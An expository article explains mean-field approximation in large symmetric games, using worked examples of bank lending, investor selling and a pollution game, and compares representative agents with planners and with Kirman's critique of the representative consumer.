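# Mean-field approximation in large symmetric games: how many similar players reduce to one representative agent

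## Games with many similar players and why they are hard to solve

Mean-field approximation is a method for analysing games with many similar players. It suits games in which the others affect each player only through an aggregate, such as the average price in a firm's market or the number of cars on each road a driver might take. One player among a thousand usually changes the aggregate very little, and so loses little by treating it as fixed. The analyst can then replace the game with the decision problem of one typical player, together with the condition that this player's behaviour reproduce the aggregate the player took as given. Economists, engineers and mathematicians use the method mainly because the exact game is hard to solve.

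### Banks that watch their average

A small model of bank lending has most of the ingredients. Carmona, Fouque and Sun (2013), in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk*, consider N banks whose cash reserves fluctuate at random. A bank with less than the average reserve wants to borrow, and a bank with more wants to lend. Bank i's *state* is the quantity that describes it at a given time, here the logarithm of its reserve, $X^i_t$. Its *control* is the action by which it changes that state, here the rate $\alpha^i_t$ at which it borrows from a central bank (a negative rate means that it lends). The state moves according to

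$$dX^i_t = \left[a(\bar X_t - X^i_t) + \alpha^i_t\right]dt + \sigma\, dW^i_t, \qquad \bar X_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N X^j_t .$$

Lending among the banks pulls each reserve towards the average at speed $a$. Each reserve also changes with the bank's borrowing from the central bank and with a random shock of size $\sigma$. The process $W^i$ is a Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous noise. Its changes over separate time intervals are independent, and each is normally distributed with a variance equal to the interval's length.

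A game of this kind, in continuous time and with a differential equation for each player's state, is a *differential game*. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for choosing the control, and the *payoff* is the number the player wants to make large. Carmona and colleagues work with a cost that each bank wants to make small, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. Up to a final date T, bank i's cost is the expected value of

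$$\int_0^T \Big[\tfrac12(\alpha^i_t)^2 - q\,\alpha^i_t(\bar X_t - X^i_t) + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}(\bar X_t - X^i_t)^2\Big]dt + \tfrac{c}{2}(\bar X_T - X^i_T)^2 .$$

The first term penalises fast borrowing or lending. The term with $q$ rewards a bank for borrowing when it is below the average and for lending when it is above. A regulator can raise $q$ by lowering fees. The term with $\kappa$ penalises distance from the average during the game, and the term with $c$ penalises it at the end.

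A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, or the lowest cost, given the other players' strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium* every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by deviating alone. The bank game is a *symmetric game* because all banks have the same $a$, $\sigma$, $q$, $\kappa$ and $c$, and swapping two of them changes only their labels.

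In a one-shot game, where all N players act once and simultaneously, symmetry lets the analyst look for one equilibrium strategy rather than N. *A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) gives the standard argument. Suppose that all players but one use the same strategy $\pi$, and let $R(\pi)$ be the set of best responses of the remaining player. If $\pi$ belongs to $R(\pi)$, then "everyone plays $\pi$" is a Nash equilibrium, because every player faces the same problem. Such a $\pi$ exists if payoffs are continuous, the set of actions is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), and players may randomise over their actions. Working out $R(\pi)$ still means finding a best response to N − 1 other players, which is the step that takes the most computation in a dynamic game.

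Symmetry also limits what a player must know about the others. If swapping two rivals leaves bank i's cost unchanged, the cost can depend on how many rivals hold each level of reserves, but not on which ones do. The *empirical distribution*, which puts weight 1/N on each player's state, records this information. In *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010) call games with this property "anonymous" and leave the player's own state out of the count, so each rival has weight 1/(N − 1).

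The bank game uses only the *population average*, the mean of all players' states (or, in other games, of their actions). The average $\bar X$ includes bank i's own reserve, but this only changes the scale, since $\bar X - X^i$ equals (N − 1)/N times the difference between the other banks' average reserve and bank i's reserve.

The average is enough when the other players affect the dynamics and payoffs only through it, and its future follows from its present value without further detail about individual players' states. The bank game meets the second requirement when banks follow linear rules. If every bank borrows at the rate $k(\bar X - X^i)$, the gaps sum to zero across banks, so the average moves only with the noise, however spread out the reserves are. If a bank's cost also depended on the share of banks in default, the model would need the whole empirical distribution. Suppose default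 means a log-reserve below −0.7, the level used in Carmona and colleagues' simulations. Ten banks at zero have the same average as five banks at +1 and five at −1, but none of the banks in the first group are in default, while half of those in the second are.

For some games, a model must track even more than the distribution of states. In an example from *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts* (Yang, 2015), firms sell the same product out of limited inventories. Demand at one firm depends on the prices of all the others, and those prices may depend on how much stock each firm has left. Yang's general model therefore tracks the joint distribution of states and actions.

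### Strategies and noise

An *open-loop strategy* is a plan that depends only on time and the noise. If bank 1 deviates from its plan, the other banks' borrowing rates don't change, because they don't depend on bank 1's reserve.

A *closed-loop strategy* is a rule that reacts to the players' current states, such as the rule $k(\bar X - X^i)$ above. If bank 1 borrows more under such rules, the average rises and every other bank borrows a little more in response. Bank 1 has to account for this reaction when it considers deviating, so the same game can have different equilibria under the two kinds of strategy.

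The shocks $W^i$ are *individual noise*: each hits one bank only. In the average, one bank's good luck partly cancels another's bad luck.

*Common noise* affects all players at once, as a financial panic would. Carmona and colleagues add it by replacing $W^i$ with $\rho W^0 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W^i$, where $W^0$ is the same for every bank and $\rho$ sets its strength. Averaging over more banks does not remove $W^0$.

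### Why the exact problem grows out of reach

With closed-loop strategies and only individual noise, bank i has to know the expected future cost of each possible position to choose a borrowing rate today. Its *value function* $v^i(t, x^1, \dots, x^N)$ is the lowest expected cost it can reach from time t onwards if the reserves at time t are $x^1, \dots, x^N$ and the other banks keep to their rules. The function depends on all N reserves because, in general, the rivals' reserves today affect what the rivals do tomorrow.

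The cost from now on equals the cost over the next instant plus the expected cost after it. Writing this out for a very short instant gives a differential equation for $v^i$:

$$-\partial_t v^i = \min_{\alpha}\Big\{\tfrac12\alpha^2 - q\alpha(\bar x - x^i) + \alpha\,\partial_i v^i\Big\} + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}(\bar x - x^i)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^N a(\bar x - x^k)\,\partial_k v^i + \sum_{k\neq i}\alpha^k\,\partial_k v^i + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{k=1}^N \partial_{kk} v^i .$$

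Here $\partial_k v^i$ is the rate at which bank i's future cost changes with bank k's reserve. Minimising over $\alpha$ gives bank i's best rate, $\alpha^i = q(\bar x - x^i) - \partial_i v^i$. Bank k's best rate is likewise $\alpha^k = q(\bar x - x^k) - \partial_k v^k$. Because $\alpha^k$ appears in bank i's equation, substituting this formula for each other bank puts a derivative of every other bank's value function into the equation for $v^i$. The analyst must therefore solve N equations together for N unknown functions, each of N states and time.

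A computer would normally store each value function on a grid. With ten points for each bank's reserve, the grid for $N$ banks has $10^N$ points. Three banks need a thousand points, ten banks need ten billion, and eighty banks need about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

This count somewhat overstates the difficulty of symmetric games. The N value functions are one function with its arguments relabelled, and that function stays the same when two rivals swap reserves. We therefore need to track only bank i's own grid point and the number of rivals at each of the ten points. For ten banks, this cuts ten billion combinations to a manageable 486,200, but a hundred banks still leave about 39 trillion. These counts are also this low only because each bank has a single state variable. If each player has two, say an inventory and a unit cost, with ten grid points for each, then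 a hundred players produce roughly $2 \times 10^{60}$ combinations even after the relabelling.

Carmona and colleagues find exact equilibria of the bank game for any N, but they attribute this to its very special form, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs, and interaction through the average. They describe stochastic differential games with many players as "usually not tractable". Discrete-time models in economics have the same problem. The usual solution concept there is Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy depends on the current state of all players. Adlakha and colleagues say that computing it is infeasible in many problems of practical interest.

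Large games also pose problems that more computing power would not solve. Adlakha and colleagues doubt that the exact equilibrium describes real behaviour, since it is hard to believe that a firm with many rivals tracks every one of them. Writing from an engineering perspective, Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) make a similar point in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*. They note that each player would need full information on everyone else's states and parameters to carry out exact Nash strategies. For finite games over many periods, Yang adds that the equilibria known to exist tend to have complicated forms and require a high degree of coordination among players. In the pricing example, what the firms should do may also depend on how much they know about one another's stock.

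### From a continuum of traders to mean field games

The remedy is to study a population so large that no single player affects the outcome. Więcek and Altman (2014), in *Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games with Undiscounted Rewards*, trace an early version of this idea to Wardrop's 1952 model of route choice in road traffic, in which each driver is a negligible part of the flow. The classic statement in economics is Aumann's *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964). Economists had long assumed perfect competition, in which no trader can influence prices, while using models with finitely many traders. Aumann pointed out that this is inconsistent, because one trader among finitely many always has some influence. He instead represented traders as the points of the interval from 0 to 1 and replaced sums with integrals. Changing a function at a single point does not change its integral,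 so a single trader has no effect on the total.

Assuming a continuum of traders let Aumann prove a theorem about the *core* of a market, which is the set of allocations that no group of traders can improve on by trading only among themselves. With a continuum of traders, the core coincides with the allocations that trade at market-clearing prices can produce, whereas in a finite market it usually contains others as well. Aumann regarded the continuum as an approximation to a large finite market, much as fluid mechanics treats a finite number of molecules as a continuous fluid. He said the approximation is not appropriate for a market with a participant the size of General Motors.

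Aumann's traders respond to prices or form coalitions, but they do not play a game in Nash's sense. *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (Schmeidler, 1973) extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players. Under a restriction on the payoffs, Schmeidler also obtained an equilibrium in which players do not have to randomise. The game is played only once, so the players have no state that changes over time.

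Jovanovic and Rosenthal added the state in 1988, in what they called anonymous sequential games. As Więcek and Altman set out the model, a player in state $s$ who takes action $a$ receives a reward $u(s, a, \tau)$, where $\tau$ is the distribution of states and actions across the whole population. The player's next state is then random, with probabilities $Q(\cdot \mid s, a, \tau)$. Adding up over the population gives next period's distribution of states:

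$$\Phi(\cdot \mid \tau) = \sum_{s}\sum_{a} Q(\cdot \mid s, a, \tau)\,\tau_{sa} .$$

The population's path is deterministic even though each player's path is random. Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists in this setting, with players who maximise discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Bergin and Bernhardt, 1989) extended the result to populations that face aggregate shocks. However, Adlakha and colleagues note that Jovanovic and Rosenthal did not prove that their infinite-population equilibrium approximates an equilibrium of a large finite game.

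Around 2005, two groups independently introduced mean field games, which applied the idea to differential games. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, took the name from physics, where a "mean field" stands in for the combined effect of very many particles on any one of them. Their main contribution was a new system of two differential equations. One runs backward in time and describes a player's best choices, while the other runs forward and describes how the population's distribution moves. For the problems they surveyed, Lasry and Lions reported that the equations essentially have unique solutions. The setting affects which results hold. *Dynamic Population Games* (2021), which studies players who move between discrete states, warns that its results do not generally apply to classical mean field games with Brownian motion, or the other way round.

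Huang and colleagues came to the problem from control engineering, where their earlier applications included wireless power control. They wanted strategies that a player could carry out knowing only its own state and some statistics about the population. To find them, they looked for a population path and a set of strategies such that the strategies are optimal given the path and also generate it. In their 2006 paper, they extended this method from mostly linear models to nonlinear ones, then examined how close the resulting strategies come to a Nash equilibrium in the game with finitely many players.

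## The representative agent and the consistency condition

In a mean field game, one *representative agent* takes the place of the N players. The agent has the same dynamics and costs as any player in the finite game, but takes the population's path over time as given. Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle (2012), in *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games*, build this limit problem in three steps:

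1. Fix a population path, meaning a distribution $\mu_t$ of states for every time t from 0 to T.
2. Find the strategy that minimises one agent's expected cost against this path.
3. Require that the agent's state, under that strategy, have the distribution $\mu_t$ at every time t.

In symbols, step 2 is to choose the control $\alpha$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T f(X_t,\mu_t,\alpha_t)\,dt + g(X_T,\mu_T)\right] \quad\text{where}\quad dX_t = b(X_t,\mu_t,\alpha_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t .$$

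Here $f$ is the cost per unit of time, $g$ is the cost at the end, and $b$ is the speed at which the state moves apart from noise. If $X^*$ is the agent's state under the best control, step 3 is

$$\mu_t = \text{Law}(X^*_t) \quad\text{for every } t ,$$

where "Law" means probability distribution. Lacker (2014), in *A General Characterization of the Mean Field Limit for Stochastic Differential Games*, calls this requirement the *consistency condition*. A strategy and a population path that pass both tests form a *mean-field equilibrium*.

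During step 2 the agent cannot change $\mu_t$, even though the population consists entirely of agents like it. The players' joint effect enters in step 3. In the bank game only the average reserve matters, so the path is just a function $m(t)$, and the consistency condition is $m(t) = \mathbb{E}[X^*_t]$.

### A one-shot example

The three steps are easiest to follow in a game without time. Suppose each player picks a number $a$ once, and a player's payoff is highest at

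$$a = b + \lambda m ,$$

where $m$ is the average choice and $b$ is now just a constant. If $\lambda$ is positive, players want to do more when others do more, like firms matching their rivals' advertising. If it is negative they want to do less, like firms that cut output when rivals flood the market.

Fix $m$. Every player's best response is $b + \lambda m$, so this is also the average response. Consistency requires $m = b + \lambda m$, which gives

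$$m = \frac{b}{1-\lambda} \quad\text{if } \lambda \neq 1 .$$

One can try to find this number by repeated best response, which means guessing an average, computing the response to it, using that response as the next guess, and repeating. With $b = 1$ and a first guess of 0, the results depend heavily on $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Consistent average | Repeated best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … (approaches 2) |
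| −2 | 1/3 | 0, 1, −1, 3, −5, … (diverges) |
| 1 | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, … (diverges) |

When a consistent average exists, each round multiplies the distance from it by $\lambda$, so the procedure converges only if $\lambda$ lies strictly between −1 and 1.

With $\lambda = -2$ there is an equilibrium at 1/3, but players overshoot it by more each time they adjust. Moving only a third of the way from the current guess to the best response instead leads to 1/3 in a single step. The consistency condition restricts where the players end up but doesn't describe how they get there, so it can have a solution that a natural adjustment process never reaches.

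With $\lambda = 1$, each player wants to choose one more than the average, which is impossible for everyone at once. A limit on actions changes this. If nobody can choose more than 10, everyone choosing 10 is consistent, because each player would like to go to 11 and cannot. (With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$, every average is consistent, a first instance of a limit problem with several solutions.)

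### The backward and forward equations

In a dynamic game, the unknown is a whole path rather than one number, and the best response is the solution of a control problem. Take the bank game with a given path $m(t)$ for the average. Let $v(t,x)$ be the representative bank's lowest expected cost from time t onwards if its log-reserve is $x$. Then

$$-\partial_t v = \min_{\alpha}\Big\{\tfrac12\alpha^2 - q\alpha(m(t)-x) + \alpha\,\partial_x v\Big\} + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}(m(t)-x)^2 + a(m(t)-x)\,\partial_x v + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\partial_{xx}v ,$$

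with $v(T,x) = \tfrac{c}{2}(m(T)-x)^2$. The left side is the rate at which the remaining cost falls as time passes with the reserve held fixed. The terms with $\tfrac12\alpha^2$, $q$, $\kappa$ and $a$ have the same meaning as in the finite game, and $\alpha\,\partial_x v$ is the effect of borrowing on future cost. The last term is the effect of noise, which raises expected cost where $v$ curves upwards.

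This is the finite game's equation without the rivals' reserves, so the other banks enter only through $m(t)$. We now solve for one function of one reserve instead of N functions of N reserves. With ten grid points per reserve, the grid has ten points instead of $10^N$. The best borrowing rate is $\alpha^*(t,x) = q(m(t)-x) - \partial_x v(t,x)$.

The second equation describes the population. If every bank uses the rule $\alpha^*$, the density $\mu(t,x)$ of banks at log-reserve $x$ satisfies

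$$\partial_t \mu = -\partial_x\Big\{\big[a(m(t)-x)+\alpha^*(t,x)\big]\mu\Big\} + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\partial_{xx}\mu , \qquad \mu(0,x) = \mu_0(x) .$$

The square brackets contain the speed at which a bank at $x$ moves, so the first term on the right is the net flow of banks into $x$. The second term describes how the banks spread out as their individual shocks push them in different directions. Consistency requires $m(t) = \int x\,\mu(t,x)\,dx$.

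Mathematicians call the value equation the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation and the population equation the Kolmogorov forward or Fokker–Planck equation. The value equation runs backward from the final cost at T, while the population equation runs forward from the initial distribution at 0. Neither can be solved on its own, because a bank's choice today depends on where the average will go, which in turn depends on what all the banks choose today.

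Cardaliaguet proves that a solution exists, for a related class of models, by treating this circle as a map. Given any population path, one solves the backward equation against it and puts the resulting strategy into the forward equation to get a new path. A path that the map leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. If costs are bounded and vary smoothly enough with the state and the distribution, the map is continuous and keeps paths inside a compact, convex set, so Schauder's theorem guarantees an unchanged path. Boundedness has much the same role as the cap of 10 in the one-shot game. As with $\lambda = -2$, an equilibrium exists, but applying the map repeatedly may not lead to it. Huang and colleagues' existence theorem adds a condition on "gain", roughly how much the map amplifies a change in the assumed path. This condition is the counterpart of requiring $\lambda$ to be small.

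### Investors who sell before the others do

One of Cardaliaguet's examples is simple enough to solve by hand. A large group of investors wants to sell its shares by time T. An investor with $Q_t$ shares trades at rate $\alpha_t = dQ_t/dt$, which is negative for a seller, and pays trading costs of $\kappa\alpha_t^2$ per unit of time ($\kappa$ is now a trading cost). The price drifts at the rate $\theta\bar\alpha_t$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is the average trading rate, so selling by the group pushes the price down. The price also moves randomly, but this doesn't affect the solution because investors care only about expected wealth. The original example penalises unsold shares, but to keep things short, we instead require everyone to hold exactly zero at T.

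Fix the path $\bar\alpha_t$. An investor who delays selling a share for a moment loses the fall in price over that moment. At the optimum, the marginal trading cost $2\kappa|\alpha_t|$ must fall by the same amount, or the investor would do better to shift some sales earlier or later. This gives

$$2\kappa\,\frac{d\alpha_t}{dt} = -\theta\bar\alpha_t .$$

Averaging over investors turns $\alpha_t$ into $\bar\alpha_t$, and so

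$$\bar\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_0\, e^{-\theta t/2\kappa} .$$

Without price impact ($\theta = 0$), investors would sell at a steady pace. With $\theta T/2\kappa = 1$, they sell about 62% of their shares in the first half of the period, because each correctly expects the others to sell early.

This works only if investors forecast the group correctly. If they all expected steady selling, their best response would be to sell 62.5% in the first half, which contradicts the forecast (though it is close to the equilibrium). Economists call correct forecasts *rational expectations*. QuantEcon's lecture *Rational Expectations Equilibrium* describes equilibrium as a fixed point of the mapping from the law of motion people perceive to the one their behaviour produces.

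Carmona (2020), in *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory*, finds the same procedure in macroeconomic models presented without reference to Nash equilibrium. The modeller takes the aggregates as given, lets everyone optimise, and then checks that markets clear. This assumes that people forecast the aggregates correctly, which *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (2025) calls "arguably a stretch" in settings this complex. Dropping the assumption means using the perceived population path in the backward equation and the actual one in the forward equation.

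### What one agent can stand for

Because the game is symmetric, one solution serves for everyone. It doesn't follow that all players do the same thing.

All agents follow the same path if they start from the same state, there is no noise, and the best response is unique. The distribution $\mu_t$ is then a single point moving along that path. If the agents start from different states, they use the same rule but follow different paths. In the selling example, an investor who starts with more shares than average sells the excess at a constant speed, in addition to what the average investor sells.

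Individual noise separates players who start out identical. Suppose that lending and borrowing together pull each bank's log-reserve towards an average of zero at speed 2, and that $\sigma = 1$. The log-reserves eventually settle into a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 8% of banks are below −0.7, the default level used earlier, at any given time. The representative bank has the same probability of being below that level. It represents the population in the sense that its probabilities equal the population's proportions. Its average path alone would not show that any banks fall below the default level.

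Identical players can even spread out without noise or different starting points. In a static example from Cardaliaguet, players choose positions on a line. Position $x$ costs $x^2/2$ for its distance from the centre plus $\log \mu(x)$ for crowding, where $\mu(x)$ is the density of players there. If everyone gathered at the centre, each would want to leave. In equilibrium all positions must cost the same, which happens when

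$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2} ,$$

the standard normal density. The consistency condition here is that every position people occupy is a best response to the distribution. Many positions are best responses at once, and the equilibrium fixes how many players choose each.

A population with several types of player needs a representative agent for each type. Huang and colleagues allow K classes of player, with class k making up a share $\pi_k$ of the population. Each class has its own value function and its own distribution $\mu^k_t$, and an agent in any class responds to the mixture $\sum_k \pi_k\mu^k_t$. The number of equations grows with the number of classes but not with the number of players, so three types of bank require three backward and three forward equations whether there are a thousand banks or a million. The method becomes less useful as the number of classes approaches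 the number of players.

### The representative consumer of macroeconomics

Economists also use "representative agent" to mean an invented player whose choice matches the population average. Suppose half the players in the one-shot game have $b = 0$ and half have $b = 2$, all with $\lambda = 0.5$. The consistent average is 2, with the first group choosing 1 and the second choosing 3. An invented player with $b = 1$ would choose 2, which equals the average, but nobody in the population has these preferences or makes this choice.

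The representative agent in a mean field game is an actual member of the population, or of one class in it. The representative consumer in many macroeconomic models is instead an invented player whose choices match the total for a varied population. Hartley (1996), in *Retrospectives*, traces this idea to Alfred Marshall's "representative firm", which Marshall used to describe the supply curve of an industry whose firms differ.

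Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that the macroeconomic figure deserves "a decent burial", for four reasons:

- **Aggregates need not behave like individuals.** Work by Sonnenschein and Debreu in the 1970s showed that a market's excess demand (demand minus supply at each set of prices) inherits very little from textbook consumers. It is continuous, it satisfies the budget constraint, and it depends only on relative prices. Beyond that, almost anything can happen, including many unstable equilibria. Kirman and Koch later showed that this remains true when everyone has the same preferences and nearly the same income.
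- **Policy can change who the representative is.** New margin requirements in a stock market bind some traders and not others. An invented trader who matched total behaviour before the change may not match it afterwards.
- **The representative's preferences can be the reverse of everyone's.** In an example by Jerison, the representative prefers situation A to situation B while both of the people represented prefer B to A.
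- **Tests become ambiguous.** If the data reject such a model, the fault may lie with the theory of behaviour or with the assumption that one individual can stand for all.

Later work supports the first objection. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a representative who inherits the structure of the population's preferences exists only under strong restrictions, including that each person's utility be linear in the allocation. But when suitable conditions hold, QuantEcon's *Gorman Aggregation* shows how to solve for the aggregates with one agent and then work out each household's consumption.

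The first three objections are much weaker against a mean field game. The population average does not have to maximise anything, since the analyst computes it from the distribution of individual behaviour. If margin rules bind only investors with little cash, the modeller can include cash in the state, and the distribution then shows how many investors the rules bind before and after the change. As for welfare, players who start from the same state have the same expected cost, so they agree in advance about which policy is better. If they start from different states, $v(0,x)$ shows who gains and who loses, but the model does not determine how to weigh the gains against the losses.

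Here too, however, identical players do not guarantee that an equilibrium exists or that repeated best response can reach it. Both problems occurred in the one-shot game, where all players were identical.

The objection about testing applies in full to mean field games, because they also assume that players are the same, at least within each class. Kirman discusses symmetric games in which the analyst studies only one player, and argues that this approach avoids the basic issue of what happens when individuals have conflicting interests and replaces "one sort of representative agent with another". Adding classes answers part of this criticism if the modeller can identify the classes.

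The mean-field approximation does not meet Kirman's further demand for models in which people deal directly with a limited set of others. If each bank lends to only three or four partners, the average over all banks is the wrong aggregate for modelling its decisions, however many banks there are.

### The planner

The representative agent is also easy to confuse with a *planner*, a hypothetical decision-maker who chooses everyone's strategy to maximise average payoff (or minimise average cost). The only difference in symbols is that $\text{Law}(X_t)$ replaces $\mu_t$ in the cost and the dynamics before the minimisation in the planner's problem, and after it in the representative agent's. Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle attribute the difference to "the timing of the optimization".

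In a one-shot game with a smooth payoff $u(a,m)$, the agent maximises over $a$ with $m$ fixed, and consistency then sets $m = a$. The planner sets $m = a$ first and maximises $u(a,a)$. The conditions for an interior optimum are

$$\text{agent: } \frac{\partial u}{\partial a} = 0 , \qquad\qquad \text{planner: } \frac{\partial u}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial u}{\partial m} = 0 , \qquad\qquad \text{both at } m = a .$$

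The extra term is the effect that each player's choice has on everyone else through the average. An individual ignores it because one player hardly moves $m$, but the planner includes it because the planner moves all players together. The two answers therefore generally differ, even as the population grows. In dynamic games, a similar term appears in the planner's equation for the marginal value of a state.

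To avoid mixing up the two problems, macroeconomists use a device that QuantEcon calls "Big K, little k". They write $k$ for one household's capital and $K$ for the economy's, and set them equal only after the household has optimised. Setting them equal earlier solves the planner's problem instead.

The mean field game and the planner's problem are limits of different finite problems. The mean field game corresponds to players who each consider deviating alone. *Limit theory for controlled McKean-Vlasov dynamics* (2016) shows that the planner's problem is the limit of systems under joint control, with near-optimal joint strategies approaching the planner's optimal ones as the number of states grows.

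An equilibrium can still be the solution of some minimisation problem, which adds to the confusion. Suppose the crowding cost in the position game is $\mu(x)$ itself rather than its logarithm. The equilibrium then minimises

$$\int \Big[\tfrac{x^2}{2}\,\mu(x) + \tfrac12\,\mu(x)^2\Big]dx ,$$

but the population's average cost has $\mu(x)^2$ in place of $\tfrac12\mu(x)^2$. The minimisation is a convenient way to compute the equilibrium, but it counts only half the cost of crowding. A planner would count all of it and spread the players more widely.

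## When one player's effect on the average can be ignored

The representative agent takes the population average as given, but in the finite game each player's action is part of that average. If a player changes its action by $x$ and the others keep theirs fixed, the average changes by $x/N$. The first premise of the mean-field argument is that a player loses little by ignoring this change.

One player's effect on the average can be ignored only if it shrinks like 1/N as the number of players, N, grows. Payoffs must also vary smoothly with the average, since otherwise a tiny change in it could have a large effect on them. And the other players must not react in a way that magnifies one player's action, as depositors do when a few withdrawals start a bank run.

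### A pollution game

All three assumptions hold in a simple game without noise. N factories share a lake. Factory i emits at the rate $a_i$ and earns $a_i - a_i^2/2$ per unit of time, which is highest at $a_i = 1$. The stock of pollution $S$ costs every factory $\kappa S$ per unit of time ($\kappa$ is now a rate of damage). With a discount rate of $r$, factory i maximises

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\Big(a_i - \tfrac12 a_i^2 - \kappa S\Big)dt \quad\text{where}\quad \frac{dS}{dt} = \bar a - \delta S .$$

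Here $\bar a$ is average emissions and $\delta$ is the rate at which the lake cleans itself. Quadratic revenue and damage proportional to the stock are common choices in this literature. *A Pollution Control Problem for the Aluminum Production in Eastern Siberia* (Gromova, Tur and Barsuk, 2020) uses them for three smelters, and *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games* (2019) uses them for $n$ players who differ from one another. In both models, however, the stock grows with total rather than average emissions.

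A unit of average emissions adds one unit to the stock, and $e^{-\delta u}$ of it is left after a time $u$. The discounted damage to each factory is therefore

$$p = \int_0^\infty \kappa\, e^{-(r+\delta)u}\,du = \frac{\kappa}{r+\delta} .$$

We can use this to remove the stock from the problem. Apart from a constant that depends on the initial stock, factory i's payoff is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\Big(a_i - \tfrac12 a_i^2 - p\,\bar a\Big)dt .$$

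Today's emissions no longer affect which emissions are best tomorrow, so the factory can maximise the bracket at each moment separately. Its own emissions have weight 1/N in $\bar a$, so the condition for a maximum is $1 - a_i - p/N = 0$. The representative agent holds $\bar a$ fixed, and the planner moves all emissions together and counts the whole of $p$. The three solutions are

$$a^{N} = 1 - \frac{\kappa}{N(r+\delta)} , \qquad a^{\text{mean field}} = 1 , \qquad a^{\text{planner}} = 1 - \frac{\kappa}{r+\delta} .$$

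In the mean field game, $\kappa$ has dropped out. However harmful the pollution is, the representative agent emits as if it were harmless. (Factory i's best emissions also don't depend on what the others emit, so nobody reacts when one factory deviates.)

With $\kappa = r = \delta = 0.05$, the damage $p$ is 0.5, and the solutions are $1 - 0.5/N$, 1 and 0.5. A factory that ignores its own effect emits 1 when $1 - 0.5/N$ would be best. Its payoff is quadratic in its own emissions, so the extra $0.5/N$ lowers its payoff by $\tfrac12(0.5/N)^2 = 0.125/N^2$ per unit of time. Dividing by the discount rate gives a total loss of $2.5/N^2$.

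If all factories move together from 1 to 0.5, the bracket in the payoff rises from $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ to $0.5 - 0.125 - 0.25 = 0.125$, which is worth 2.5 to each factory. By comparison, a factory on a lake that never got dirty would earn 10 in total.

| N | Equilibrium emissions | One factory's loss from ignoring its own effect | Each factory's gain if all switch from equilibrium to the planner's choice |
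|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 2.025 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.00025 | 2.45 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

### Why the loss is of order 1/N²

A player who ignores their own effect on the average chooses an action that differs from the best one by an amount of order 1/N. The payoff curve is flat at its top, so a small step away from the best action lowers the payoff in proportion to the square of the step. The loss is therefore only of order 1/N².

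The same reasoning gives a bound for other games. Suppose that a change of $x$ in the average changes a player's payoff by at most $L|x|$. Suppose also that, with the average fixed, a step of size $x$ away from the best action costs at least $kx^2/2$. Take a player who uses the mean-field action, and ask how much it could gain by taking its own influence into account. A step of size $x$ gains at most $Lx/N$ through the average and costs at least $kx^2/2$ directly, so the gain is at most

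$$\max_{x}\left\{\frac{Lx}{N} - \frac{kx^2}{2}\right\} = \frac{L^2}{2kN^2} .$$

In the pollution game $L = p$ and $k = 1$, and the bound is exact.

The bound is weaker when the payoff has no curvature in the player's own action. Suppose each factory can only run at full capacity or shut down, and running earns less than the $p/N$ of damage the factory does to itself. A factory that ignores this damage runs and loses the difference, which is close to $p/N$ if running earns almost nothing and is never larger than $p/N$. The bound still goes to zero as $N$ grows, but only at the rate $1/N$.

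### Negligible players and large joint harm

The table's last two columns move in opposite directions as N grows. A factory's emissions do $p/N$ of damage to each of the N factories, so the total damage stays at $p$. The factory takes into account only the damage to itself, which approaches zero as N grows. *Open and Closed Loop Nash Equilibria in Games* (Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel, 2013) gives the example of greenhouse gases, whose emitters are individually but not collectively negligible.

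The mean-field approximation can therefore be very accurate even when the behaviour it describes is bad for everyone. In a sense, the finite game lies between two limit problems, the representative agent's and the planner's. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (2023) introduces games in which each player's problem is a mixture of the two. In the pollution game, giving the planner's problem a weight of $\lambda$ leads to emissions of $1 - 0.5\lambda$, so the N-player equilibrium corresponds to $\lambda = 1/N$.

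How common is this inefficiency? Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, study games in which players steer their own states and pay a cost $F(x,m)$ that depends on their state $x$ and the population's distribution $m$. They ask when an equilibrium reaches the planner's cost from every starting distribution. If the cost of the control is separate from $F$ and there is no cost at the final date, this happens exactly when

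$$\int \frac{\delta F}{\delta m}(y,m,x)\,m(dy) = 0 \quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } m .$$

The derivative $\delta F/\delta m$ is the rate at which the cost of a player at $y$ changes when a little more of the population is at $x$, measured relative to its average over $x$. The condition then requires that moving one player from one state to another leave the total cost to everyone else unchanged.

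Few standard models satisfy this condition. In the case closest to the pollution game, the cost depends on the population but not on the player's own state, and the equilibrium is efficient from every start only if the cost is constant. If $F$ is an average of pairwise costs $\phi(x,y)$ over the other players' states $y$, efficiency requires that $\phi$ not depend on $y$, which removes the interaction.

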